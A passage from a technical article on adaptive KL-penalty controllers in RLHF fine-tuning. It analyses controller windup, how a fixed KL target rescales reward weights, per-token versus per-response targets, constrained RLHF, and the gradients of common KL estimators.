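The controller responds to the current KL, but the KL depends on everything the policy has learned so far. Coupling the rule to the recursion for the effective weight shows what this delay can do. Take one reward with a nominal weight of 1, normally distributed under the reference with a standard deviation of 1. This is also the scale to which Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model. As before, the KL is λ²/2 and the average reward is λ. For a target of 8 nats, the two updates are

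λ_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ_t) λ_t + η

β_{t+1} = β_t · [1 + 0.1 · clip(λ_t²/16 − 1, −0.2, 0.2)]

The target corresponds to λ = 4, which the tilted optimum has at β = 0.25. Suppose the developer happens to start at exactly this β, with a step size of η = 0.01. These are the approximate results:

| Step | β | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 364 | 0.00016 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 406 | 0.0001 | 8 | 4.0 |
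| 790 | 0.14 | 27 | 7.3 |
| 890 | 1.0 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 990 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,350 | 0.2 | 13 | 5.1 |

The KL starts at zero, which puts the error at its lower limit, so the controller cuts β by 2% per step even though β already has the right value. It keeps cutting β until the KL is close to the target, which takes more than 360 steps. By then β is about 1,500 times too small, and the policy is training with almost no KL penalty.

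When the KL passes 8 nats, β begins to rise, but again by at most 2% per step. It takes almost 400 steps to become large enough to stop the KL from growing, and by then the KL has reached 27 nats. β then keeps rising while the KL remains above the target. It peaks at about 1.6, more than six times the value needed, and drives the KL down to 3.4 nats. A second, smaller cycle follows.

In this example, β started at a correct value, 0.25, and the controller's adjustments caused a long oscillation. If β had stayed at 0.25, the KL would have been 5.9 nats at step 790 and would never have exceeded 8.

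The cause is that log β is a running total of past errors. The team called its rule a "log-space proportional controller" because each change in log β is proportional to the error, but engineers call summing errors in this way integral control. They call the excess that builds up while a system cannot yet reach its target windup. At the start of training, the policy is below the KL target only because it is new, but the controller lowers β as it would if the penalty were too strong.

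Other settings of the same example, all with a target of 8 nats and a starting β of 0.25, show which changes help:

| Step size η | Gain | Floor on β | Lowest β | Highest KL (nats) | Step of highest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | none | 0.0001 | 27 | 790 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | none | 0.00000004 | 30 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none | 0.09 | 15 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | none | 0.09 | 15 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 12 | 560 |
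| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 590 |

A policy that learns ten times as fast overshoots by 7 nats instead of 19, because it reaches the target after about 50 steps, before β has fallen far. Slowing the controller tenfold has the same effect on the peak, because the peak depends only on the ratio of the gain to η.

Doubling the gain makes the peak slightly worse. The controller then raises β faster once the KL passes the target, but it has also lowered β much further beforehand. Raising the starting β tenfold, to 2.5, lowers the peak only from 27 nats to 22. Setting a minimum for β is more effective because it limits the windup directly, but the developer then needs some idea of the right β in advance. Another simple remedy is to leave the controller off until the KL first comes near the target.

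In a real run η is unknown, but a developer can count how many batches the KL takes to reach 80% of the target. If it takes 100 batches, a controller with a gain of 0.1 will have reduced β to 13% of its starting value by then. If it takes 20, β will still be at 67% of its starting value, and the overshoot should be small.

### A PPO run whose reward fell

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed something similar in real training. They compared PPO with the adaptive controller to their own method, APA, which uses a fixed coefficient and fits the policy's log-probabilities directly to those of a tilted distribution by least squares. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the reward of the PPO runs rose and then fell, most visibly with smaller models.

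To find out why, they trained a 125-million-parameter model twice with PPO, once with the controller and a starting β of 0.05, and once without KL control. Without KL control, the reward converged to a higher value than APA had reached, but at a much higher KL. With the controller, the reward started to drop midway through the run. They attribute the drop to the KL term, which became much larger and dominated the reward because the policy had moved so far from the reference.

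The worked example reaches the same state around step 890, when β has risen to 1, so the penalty averages 15 while the reward averages 5.5. The update then mostly undoes earlier learning, and the average reward falls from its peak of 7.3 to 2.6 about 200 steps later.

The resemblance does not establish the cause. The ablation used one seed and compared an adaptive penalty with no penalty, not with a constant β. A constant penalty could also pull the reward down if the policy had first moved too far for some other reason. Zhu and colleagues also saw some instability in PPO without the controller, but they attribute PPO's occasional drops to the KL controller, and windup is a plausible mechanism. A run with β held at the controller's average value would have tested the cause more directly.

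The controller's speed may also have mattered. The policy generated 64 responses per round in these experiments. If the controller used the usual horizon of 10,000 responses, it could change β by at most 0.13% per round. It would then lower β slowly at the start, which limits windup, but it would also respond slowly if the KL rose suddenly.

PPO was more stable with larger models. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because the batches were smaller or because larger models gain reward with less change to the policy. In the 6-billion-parameter model, PPO controlled the KL slightly better than APA did.

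### Faster rules, bounds and PID control

Later projects changed the speed of the rule, its limits or the way it uses the error. The smallest change is in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which keeps the 2019 formula and clip but generally sets the gain to 0.2. β can then change by up to 4% per update, and at that rate it takes about 18 updates to double. As the table above shows, this makes the controller more responsive late in training but does not fix a slow start.

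In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) returned to changing β in large steps. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to analyse and write scientific arguments. Their controller has a target KL of 0.03. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% above the target (over 0.036), divides it by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below (under 0.024), and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It also keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15.

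With these bounds, β can cross its whole range in five updates. Windup is almost impossible, because β never falls below 0.02, however long the KL stays low, and can double from there in two updates. But the rule no longer guarantees the target. If a strong reward requires β = 0.3 to hold the KL at 0.03, β will stay at its upper bound of 0.15 and the KL will settle above the target. The controller then acts as a constant penalty, which would be visible in a log of β during training.

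*PowerGenie* (2026) trains a generative model to design power-converter circuits. It multiplies β by exp(α · (KL − target)), where α sets the speed of adjustment, and keeps β within bounds. The KL is measured from a frozen copy of the fine-tuned starting model. The formula doesn't clip the error, so β rises very quickly after a large overshoot. It also uses the absolute difference from the target instead of the relative one, so a developer who changes the target from 0.1 to 10 nats would have to make α about 100 times smaller for β to respond the same way to the same percentage error.

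The most elaborate version is a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller responds to the current error, its running total and its latest change. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses one to train a vision-language model that works with image tools. The rule is

β_{t+1} = β_t · [1 + 0.30 e_t + 0.05 I_t + 0.10 (e_t − e_{t−1})]

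where e_t is the error, in practice divided by the target, and I_t is the running total of the errors, limited to between −5 and 5. The target is 0.15 nats per token, inside a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20. β stays between 0.001 and 100. Zhou smooths the measured KL before computing the error and leaves out the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

According to Zhou, PID control settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule when the data change, and its controller gains keep the overshoot below 10%. The derivative term could well have this effect. Because the rule adds up changes in log β, the derivative terms sum to a value proportional to the current error. β therefore starts to rise while the KL is still below the target but climbing quickly, whereas the 2019 rule would still be lowering β.

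The integral term has the opposite effect. The proportional term already makes log β a running total of errors, so the integral term adds a running total of running totals, whose influence lasts even longer. With these gains, oscillations in the idealised loop near its target die out only if the policy closes roughly a sixth or more of its remaining gap at each update. A policy as slow as the one in the worked example closes 0.25%, so the oscillations would grow until the limits on I and β contained them. If Zhou's runs overshot by less than 10%, their KL must have responded to β much faster than that. The gains are therefore a poor default for slower training, and the integral term would be the first to remove.

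The KLs measured in *Pixelis* partly support the claim that the controller keeps the KL inside its corridor. During a later phase of training on unlabelled test questions, the KL had a median of 0.16 and a 95th percentile of 0.19, both inside the corridor. However, the reference in that phase is a slowly moving average of the policy rather than a frozen model, so the policy's total distance from its starting point can keep growing. Zhou also tested a variant that learned from simple majority votes, nominally under the same corridor. Its median KL was 0.22, so the controller alone did not keep it within the limits. The main method also skipped learning from uncertain questions, which probably helped keep its KL in the corridor.

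### Targets per response and per token

A target of 10 nats and a target of 0.15 nats may look far apart, but the first applies to a whole response and the second to an average token. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the two kinds of target can only be compared at a given length:

| Target | 24 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats per response | 0.42 per token | 0.033 per token | 0.0033 per token |
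| 0.15 nats per token | 3.6 per response | 45 per response | 450 per response |
| 0.03 nats per token | 0.72 per response | 9 per response | 90 per response |

The 10-nat target of 2019 was looser than Zhou's for continuations of 24 tokens, but at 300 tokens it would be more than four times as strict as Zhou's. The target of 0.03 in Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona is so small that it is almost certainly a per-token average. Over a few hundred tokens, it allows about as much total change as the early targets did.

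The choice between a per-token and a per-response KL target matters most when responses lengthen during training, as they often do when a model learns to reason at length or when a reward model scores long answers higher. Suppose responses grow from 300 tokens to 600 while the policy's divergence from the reference stays at 0.033 nats per token. The KL per response doubles from about 10 nats to about 20. A controller with a per-response target of 10 then raises β until the KL returns to 10, which reduces the effective weight of every reward term. The model may lose some of what it had learned about correctness or style, even though only response length changed.

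With a per-token target, the total KL allowed grows with response length. At 0.033 nats per token, it rises from 10 to 20 nats when responses double in length. For the normally distributed reward in the worked example, this raises the effective weight from 4.5 to 6.3, even though no nominal weight changes. The penalty has loosened while the logged per-token KL has stayed at its target.

A per-token target also strengthens the incentive to pad responses when a reward favours length. Suppose the policy adds 300 tokens to a 300-token response, and predicts the added text exactly as the reference does, such as a routine restatement of the question. The total KL stays at 10 nats, but the average per token halves. The controller then lowers β, which gives the length reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and pushes the policy towards still longer responses. Under a per-response target, the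 same padding leaves the measured KL, and therefore β, unchanged.

Per-response and per-token KL targets suit different purposes. The tilted optimum is defined over whole responses, so only a per-response target corresponds to a definite point on the curve of reward against KL. But a KL of 10 nats means a substantial rewrite of a short answer and a barely noticeable change to a long one. In a run that mixes short and long responses, the long ones contribute most of the average KL and so largely determine β for the short ones. When response length changes, developers should log total KL, average KL per token, length and β together, since any one of them can stay constant while the others change.

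Code does not always make it obvious whether the KL is measured per response or per token. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training language models, Lambert shows an estimate that sums the log ratios over the tokens of each response. Changing the sum to a mean takes one word in such code, but it divides the measured KL of a 300-token response by 300. If the target stays at 6, the measured KL will stay far below it, and the controller will keep lowering β until almost no penalty remains.

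### The decline of controllers

Large-scale training now rarely uses this kind of adaptive control. Lambert reports that practitioners have returned to a small constant β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, still had the adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite removed it. The open-instruct code from the Allen Institute for AI uses a constant β of 0.05.

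This is partly because rewards have changed. A verifiable reward is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so developers worry less about how far the policy moves from the reference. Lambert finds that in training on long tasks with tools, the more pressing problem is drift between the policy being updated and the one that generated the samples. Newer methods limit that drift by discarding the gradient of tokens whose probability has changed too much. Like PPO's original penalty, they control the distance from the sampling policy, but without an adaptive β.

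Simplicity is probably another reason to use a constant β. It is one setting, whereas a controller needs a target, a starting value, a gain and usually bounds, and can oscillate. A constant β also makes it easier to learn about the policy or the reward from changes in KL during training, because under a controller those changes may be delayed responses to an earlier β.

Controllers are still used, as in the examples from 2025 and 2026, and the original reason for them still holds. A researcher can compare two reward models, or several seeds, at the same distance from the reference by setting that distance directly instead of searching for a β for each run. The KL needs to be close to its target only at the checkpoints being compared. Alternatively, the researcher can save many checkpoints from runs with constant β and compare those with equal KL. This avoids the controller's dynamics but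 requires more storage and evaluation.

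## What a fixed KL target does to the weight of each reward term

When a controller settles, β stops changing and the KL stays at its target, K. If the policy has also reached its optimum at that β, it is a tilted optimum with effective weights w_i/β, as before. But the developer chose K, and β is whatever value produced it. The policy therefore solves a different problem:

maximise E[Σ w_i r_i(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) = K

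To see why, write R for the weighted sum of the rewards and π_β for the tilted optimum whose KL is K. Because π_β maximises average reward minus β times KL, every other policy π satisfies

E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_{π_β}[R] − β · K

If π also has a KL of K, the two penalties cancel, so its average reward cannot exceed that of π_β. The same is true if its KL is below K. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives this solution for sequences in which each token depends on a limited context. In that paper, β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here.

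β is now the Lagrange multiplier of the KL constraint. It equals the rate at which the best attainable reward rises with K: at β = 0.25, another 0.1 nats of KL allows about 0.025 more points of reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe the 2019 controller in these terms. Its error, the KL minus the target, points in the direction in which a standard method would update the multiplier. A final β of 0.25 in the log of such a run is therefore a result of training, like the average reward.

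### Rescaling the weights and adding a term

Suppose the weighted sum of the rewards is normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviation σ. The tilted optimum has a KL of σ²/(2β²). Setting this equal to K gives

β = σ/√(2K) and λ_i = w_i · √(2K)/σ

Multiplying every nominal weight by the same positive constant multiplies σ, and therefore β, by that constant, so the effective weights stay the same. This holds for any reward distribution, because rescaling the total reward does not change which policy has the highest expected reward at a given KL. With a constant β, doubling every nominal weight doubles every effective weight and, if the total reward is normally distributed, quadruples the KL.

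In a run with one reward and a KL target, the nominal weight therefore has no effect on the settled policy. With two rewards, only the ratio of their weights matters, so a search over both weights repeats many equivalent settings. The controller takes time to cancel a change in the weights, however. If a developer doubles all the weights halfway through a run, the rewards have more influence relative to the KL penalty until the controller has doubled β.

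Adding a term increases σ and so reduces the effective weight of the existing terms. In the controller example, with K = 8 and one term of weight 1 and variance 1, β was 0.25 and the effective weight was 4. Adding a second, independent term with the same weight and variance raises σ to √2 and β to 0.354, which lowers each effective weight to 2.83. If the developer had held β at 0.25, both effective weights would be 4 and the KL would be 16 nats.

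Other nominal weights for the second term give these results:

| Nominal weight of second term | β at K = 8 | Effective weight of first term | Effective weight of second term | KL if β stays at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 4.00 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 3.98 | 0.40 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 1.79 | 3.58 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.275 | 0.78 | 3.92 | 208 |

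Adding a second term with a small weight barely reduces the first term's effective weight, because variances add and a weight of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 to σ². A second term with a large weight uses nearly all the KL, but its effective weight never reaches 4, however large its nominal weight, because an effective weight of 4 on one such term would use all 8 nats.

When the second term has a weight of 1, the first term's average falls from 4 to 2.83 only because the two terms share a limited KL. The rewards are independent in this example, but developers who plot the two runs can easily conclude that they conflict. Repeating the comparison at constant β would show that they don't conflict, since the first term's average would then stay at 4.

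### A reward that cannot use the whole target

The normal distribution has no ceiling, so a normally distributed reward can always use more KL. A pass/fail reward cannot. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the cost of raising the success rate from p under the reference to μ:

KL = μ ln(μ/p) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

At μ = 1 this equals −ln p, the most KL that the reward can produce at the tilted optimum. This maximum is 0.69 nats when the reference success rate p is 50%, 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%. The reward could account for all of an 8-nat target only on a task that the reference solves less than once in 3,000 attempts.

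Suppose the reference solves a task half the time, and the designer adds an independent style score with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both terms have a nominal weight of 1. The controller lowers β until the style term uses the 7.31 nats that correctness cannot, which requires λ × 0.1 = √(2 × 7.31), or λ ≈ 38. The result is very different from that of a constant β:

| | β held at 0.25 | KL target of 8 nats |
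|---|---|---|
| β | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| Effective weight of each term | 4 | 38 |
| Success rate | 98.2% | almost 100% |
| Shift in style, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Total KL | 0.68 nats | 8 nats |

The extra 7.3 nats add less than two percentage points of accuracy and move the average style score to a level that the reference would reach about once in 15,000 responses. The designer may have meant style to be a minor consideration, since its score varies so little, but style accounts for over 90% of the KL. The imbalance is worse on easier tasks. On a harder task, where the reference succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, correctness would use 6.9 nats and the style term's effective weight would be about 15.

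In training, this would appear as a delayed change in style. Accuracy rises first and levels off while the KL is still below its target. The controller keeps lowering β, and the style score starts to climb although nobody has changed its weight. A developer who sees β still falling after accuracy has leveled off should check what else is changing in the responses.

Per-token targets can leave even more KL unused by the main reward. A target of 0.03 nats per token allows 90 nats over a 3,000-token solution, but a pass/fail reward with a 1% reference success rate can use at most 4.6 nats, however long the solution is.

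If the run has no other reward term, no positive β meets the KL target, so the controller drives β towards zero. In theory this is harmless, because Dymetman shows that the tilted optimum then approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This limit's KL is −ln p, which is still below the target.

A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman argues that at small β, training then favours policies that concentrate on a few correct responses, because these are easier for a language model to produce reliably. His example uses three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model predicts the third token from the second alone, so it cannot learn the rule in general. At β = 0.2, three of the nine correct sequences receive 97% of the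 probability, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence does.

In this example the base model is correct 35% of the time, so perfect accuracy requires only 1.05 nats of KL. Always producing the same one of the 27 sequences requires about 3.3 nats. The additional KL comes entirely from lost diversity, but a controller with a target of 3 nats would still count it towards the target. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, and a model this small cannot show how strong the effect is in a large one.

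### Correlated rewards

When rewards are correlated, effective weights alone are a poor guide to how much each reward improves. Take the two equally weighted terms of variance 1 again, at K = 8, with different correlations under the reference:

| Correlation | β | Effective weight of each term | Average of each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
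| 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

Positively correlated rewards have lower effective weights, but their averages are higher because optimizing each term also raises the other. When the rewards conflict, their sum varies little under the reference policy, so the controller lowers β. At a correlation of −0.9, the policy moves 8 nats from the reference for an average gain of 0.9 on each term. With β held at 0.25, it would move 1.6 nats and gain 0.4 on each. A fixed target therefore shifts the policy further toward rare responses that score well on both rewards. This is useful if those responses are good, but it also selects for responses that the reward models score incorrectly.

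### KL that earns no reward, and prompts that share a β

Drift from sampling noise and shared parameters does not increase reward but still counts towards the KL target, which leaves less KL for the reward terms. If this drift accounts for 3 of the 8 nats, 5 remain for the reward terms, and a single term with variance 1 has an effective weight of √10, about 3.2, instead of 4. With β held at 0.25, the effective weight would stay at 4 and the total KL would be 11 nats.

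If drift accumulates over a long run, the controller raises β, and the model gradually loses some of the behaviour it learned from the rewards. The higher β also reduces the drift, which limits the loss. Such drift would explain the gap Ziegler and colleagues found between PPO and the optimum.

The prompts in a batch also share the KL target, because the controller measures the average KL over all of them. Every prompt has the same β, so at the optimum a prompt's KL is proportional to the variance of its reward, unless the algorithm first divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose half the prompts have a reward standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.2. A target of 8 nats then gives β = 0.18, with a KL of 15.4 nats on the first half and 0.6 nats on the second.

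This allocation yields the most total reward for a given average KL, but it makes the effective weights depend on the mix of prompts. If a developer replaces half of a uniform prompt set with questions on which every response earns the same reward, the KL on those questions is zero. The controller then lowers β from 0.25 to 0.18 to keep the average at 8 nats, and the policy moves further on the remaining prompts, where the KL doubles from 8 nats to 16.

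### Adaptive control in a study of multiple styles

These effects could matter in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), where De Langis, Koo and Kang used adaptive KL control while training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to complete four-word prompts in two or three styles at once. A classifier scored each style. They searched for an initial β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats because, in their experience, runs with larger KLs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the classifiers.

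If a controller settles fully, the initial β should not matter and the final KL should be close to the target. The team had to search for the initial β and screen the final KL, which suggests that its runs did not always settle. The predictions for a fixed target therefore hold only approximately.

Their preferred method adjusts each style's weight during training according to the gradient of its classifier's loss, and makes the weights add up to 1. The simpler methods in the comparison average the style scores. Adding a third style therefore reduces each nominal weight from about 1/2 to 1/3. At constant β, this would cut each effective weight by a third. At a fixed KL target, the change in overall reward scale cancels, leaving only the dilution from the added style, which is about 18% if the styles are independent and have equal variance.

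Adding a third style made both original styles less frequent in three of the four models. Adding emotional neutrality to a positive, formal model cut positive responses from 86% to 69% and formal ones from 76% to 56%. Adding toxicity to a negative, informal model cut negative responses from 66% to 58% and informal ones from 77% to 68%. But adding irony to the positive, formal model barely changed either style: positive responses went from 86% to 85% and formal ones from 76% to 78%.

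Dilution would explain the three declines, but so would conflict between the styles, since an emotionally neutral text is unlikely to sound positive. The irony result shows that dilution did not dominate every run. Comparing runs at constant β, with the nominal weights of the first two styles held fixed, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

De Langis and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty suppresses style combinations that are rare in the base model. Negative, formal text, the rarest combination, rose from 7% of responses to only 37.5% after training, while positive, formal text rose from 35% to 70%. But the odds of the rare combination grew by a factor of 8, compared with 4.4 for the common one, so it finished lower only because it started much lower. The tilted optimum gives the same pattern without any extra obstacle to learning rare combinations.

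The KL limit also doesn't explain why the rare combination stopped at 37.5%. Raising its frequency from 7% to 37.5% requires a KL of about 0.4 nats, and raising it to 100% would require only 2.7. In any run whose final KL was well above these figures, most of the KL must have come from other changes in the text.

### When to fix the target and when to fix β

A fixed KL target is most useful when the reward scales are arbitrary. De Langis and colleagues compared rewards based on classifier probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, with rewards based on raw classifier outputs, which have a much wider range. Holding KL equal keeps the second kind from doing better just because its numbers are larger, which could happen at a constant β.

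Constant β is usually the better choice for testing whether an added reward term helps. It leaves the effective weights of the existing terms unchanged, so any decline in their averages comes from real interaction between the rewards. At constant KL, the test instead measures whether the new term's benefit outweighs the reductions in the other rewards needed to keep KL fixed. That comparison is sensible if total KL really is limited.

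Developers also can't tell from the distance alone which reward produced it. For example, 8 nats can be compared to best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one. By the formula that Balasundaram and Rameshwar use, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two responses tie, so 8 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 8,100. The formula is the same whichever reward is used to score the responses, so 8 nats can consist of a moderate improvement in several qualities or an extreme shift in one minor style score.

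A constant β keeps the same trade-off between reward and KL only if the scale of the reward stays fixed. The scale of a 0/1 correctness check is fixed, but that of a retrained reward model may not be. If the spread of its scores doubles, the reward counts twice as much relative to the KL penalty at the same β. Even with a 0/1 reward, the final success rate depends on how often the base model succeeds.

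Dymetman therefore proposes choosing a target success rate instead. For a target of 90%, β should be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time. A developer can estimate the base model's success rate from a batch of samples and compute β from it. This method suits the saturating example better than a KL target does, because it stops increasing the pull once the model is accurate enough. It still uses a single β for all the reward terms, so the strength of any style reward would depend on the main task's difficulty.

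### Multipliers on the reward terms

Constrained RLHF gives each reward its own multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues reverse the usual problem: they minimise the KL to the reference, subject to a required average θ_i for each reward. The training objective becomes

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μ_i (E[r_i] − θ_i)

where each μ_i is a Lagrange multiplier that rises when its reward is below the required level and falls when it is above. The KL has a coefficient of 1, so the optimum is the reference probability times exp(Σ μ_i r_i), rescaled. The multipliers are themselves the effective weights.

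When each reward has a required average, adding a term no longer dilutes the others. The total KL then depends on those requirements and isn't chosen directly. With two independent, normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and a required average of 4 for each, both effective weights are 4 and the KL is 16 nats. If the rewards have a correlation of 0.5, increasing one also increases the other, so both weights fall to 2.7 and the KL falls to 10.7 nats. In the pass/fail example, a required success rate of 98% fixes the weight on correctness at 3.9, regardless of the style term.

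To set the required levels, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the point where increasing each reward further makes the text worse, which they call a proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for word overlap with a human reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They first trained on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, and in both cases a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the scores from all the runs and found that the best pair of levels differed from the two separate peaks, because the rewards are correlated.

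The comparison used five random seeds per method. Ordinary PPO had a KL target of 0.5, and the team chose its reward weights after ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. Two versions of the constrained method scored higher than PPO. The slightly better one required each reward to equal its proxy point. The other required each reward only to reach at least that point, and its intent score kept rising past it, which may have somewhat reduced its quality. The equality version was also more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long, though that test used only three seeds.

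The results are very sensitive to the required levels. Levels 10% too low gave faster early progress but a lower final score. When levels were 10% too high, the KL had little influence on the policy, and the rewards rose past the point where they were useful. If the policy cannot reach a level, the multiplier keeps rising, causing the same windup as an unreachable KL target.

To limit instability, the team bounded each multiplier with a function and reduced the KL weight as the reward weights grew. With two rewards and bounded values m_1 and m_2, the effective weight on the first reward is m_1/(2 − m_1 − m_2). This weight is 0.5 when both values are 0.5, 4.5 when both are 0.9, and about 50 when both are 0.99. The multipliers in such a run no longer equal the effective weights, and small changes in m_1 or m_2 near the upper bound cause large changes in the effective weights.

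The evidence comes from a small, old model with two rewards. The evaluation score used no human judgements; it combined automatic measures of text overlap and diversity, which the team chose because they showed over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model. With one reward, a required average reward, a KL target and a constant β all select a point on the same curve of tilted optima, so separate multipliers offer no new trade-off. *L3MS Lagrange Large Language Models* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the constrained approach to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns a task while meeting application-specific requirements.

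## The KL penalty in the reward and in the loss

The calculations so far assume that every update follows the true gradient of the KL penalty. Whether it does depends on whether the code puts the penalty in the reward or in the loss, and on which formula it uses to estimate the KL. Two runs with the same β, rewards and reference model can therefore have different optima, and one combination of these settings gives no effective penalty.

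### Two routes to the gradient

PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward. The reward model scores the whole response once, but the penalty varies from token to token, so the total reward has one entry per token, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes. Each token receives −β times its log ratio, and the last token also receives the score. A token's advantage counts the rewards from that token onwards, so it includes KL from later in the response, and the value function has to predict future penalties as well as scores.

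GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, adds β times a KL estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly, so the penalty does not enter the advantage.

PPO's clipping also affects the two methods differently. If the penalty is in the reward, it is part of the advantage, so clipping a token removes the gradient from both the reward and the penalty. If the penalty is in the loss, clipping removes only the reward's gradient, and the penalty keeps acting on that token for the remaining updates from the batch.

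### Three estimates of the KL

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. With r = reference probability / policy probability, the usual formulas are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL by definition, but individual values can be negative and vary a lot. The average of r over the same responses is 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is usually less noisy when the two models are close. The average of k2 only approximates the KL.

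Suppose the reference gives two responses half the time each, and the policy gives them 80% and 20% of the time:

| | Common response (80%) | Rare response (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

By this standard, k3 looks like the best choice, and DeepSeek adopted it for GRPO as an unbiased estimate. But *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) argues that accuracy is the wrong test for a training penalty, because training uses only the penalty's gradient, not its value.

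### What each combination does on average

The KL is an average over responses that the policy writes, so changing the policy affects it in two ways. It changes how often each response occurs, and it changes the estimate k for each response. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E[k] = E[k · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇k]

When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats k as a fixed number, like any other reward, so it computes only the first term. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the program differentiates k on the sampled responses and computes only the second term.

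For k1 the second term is E[∇log π], which equals Σ ∇π(y). Probabilities always sum to 1, so this is zero. The first term must then be the whole gradient of the KL:

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]

The other combinations follow by differentiating the formulas:

- **k1 in the reward** gives the true KL gradient.
- **k1 in the loss** gives zero on average. It adds noise to the update and no penalty.
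- **k2 in the loss** gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π for each response, which is again the true gradient.
- **k3 in the loss** gives (1 − r) · ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, and −E[r ∇log π] equals −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite divergence.
- **k3 in the reward** gives the true gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the three results for the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that using k1 in the reward is equivalent to using k2 in the loss. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the reverse KL, while others call it the forward KL.

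k2 is the least accurate estimate in the table above, yet its gradient in the loss is correct. With k3 in the loss, the whole penalty comes from the term r − 1, whose only purpose was to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any number leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the penalty's gradient by the same number. At zero, the estimate becomes k1 and the penalty vanishes. The KL in the training log would look right throughout.

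A group of four responses makes the differences concrete. Take β = 0.1 and advantages that are rewards minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The last three columns show the total multiplier on each response's ∇log π:

| Reward | Log ratio | k1 in the reward | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
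| 0 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.59 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.59 |

The k1 and k2 columns differ by 0.4 in every row. This is the average penalty, which the baseline removes when the penalty is in the reward. The difference has no effect on average because it is the same for every answer. In both columns, the second correct answer gets a larger multiplier than the first, because the first is already 8 nats above its reference probability. With k3 in the loss, the two correct answers get almost the same multiplier, because 1 − r is 0.98 at 4 nats and 0.9997 at 8.

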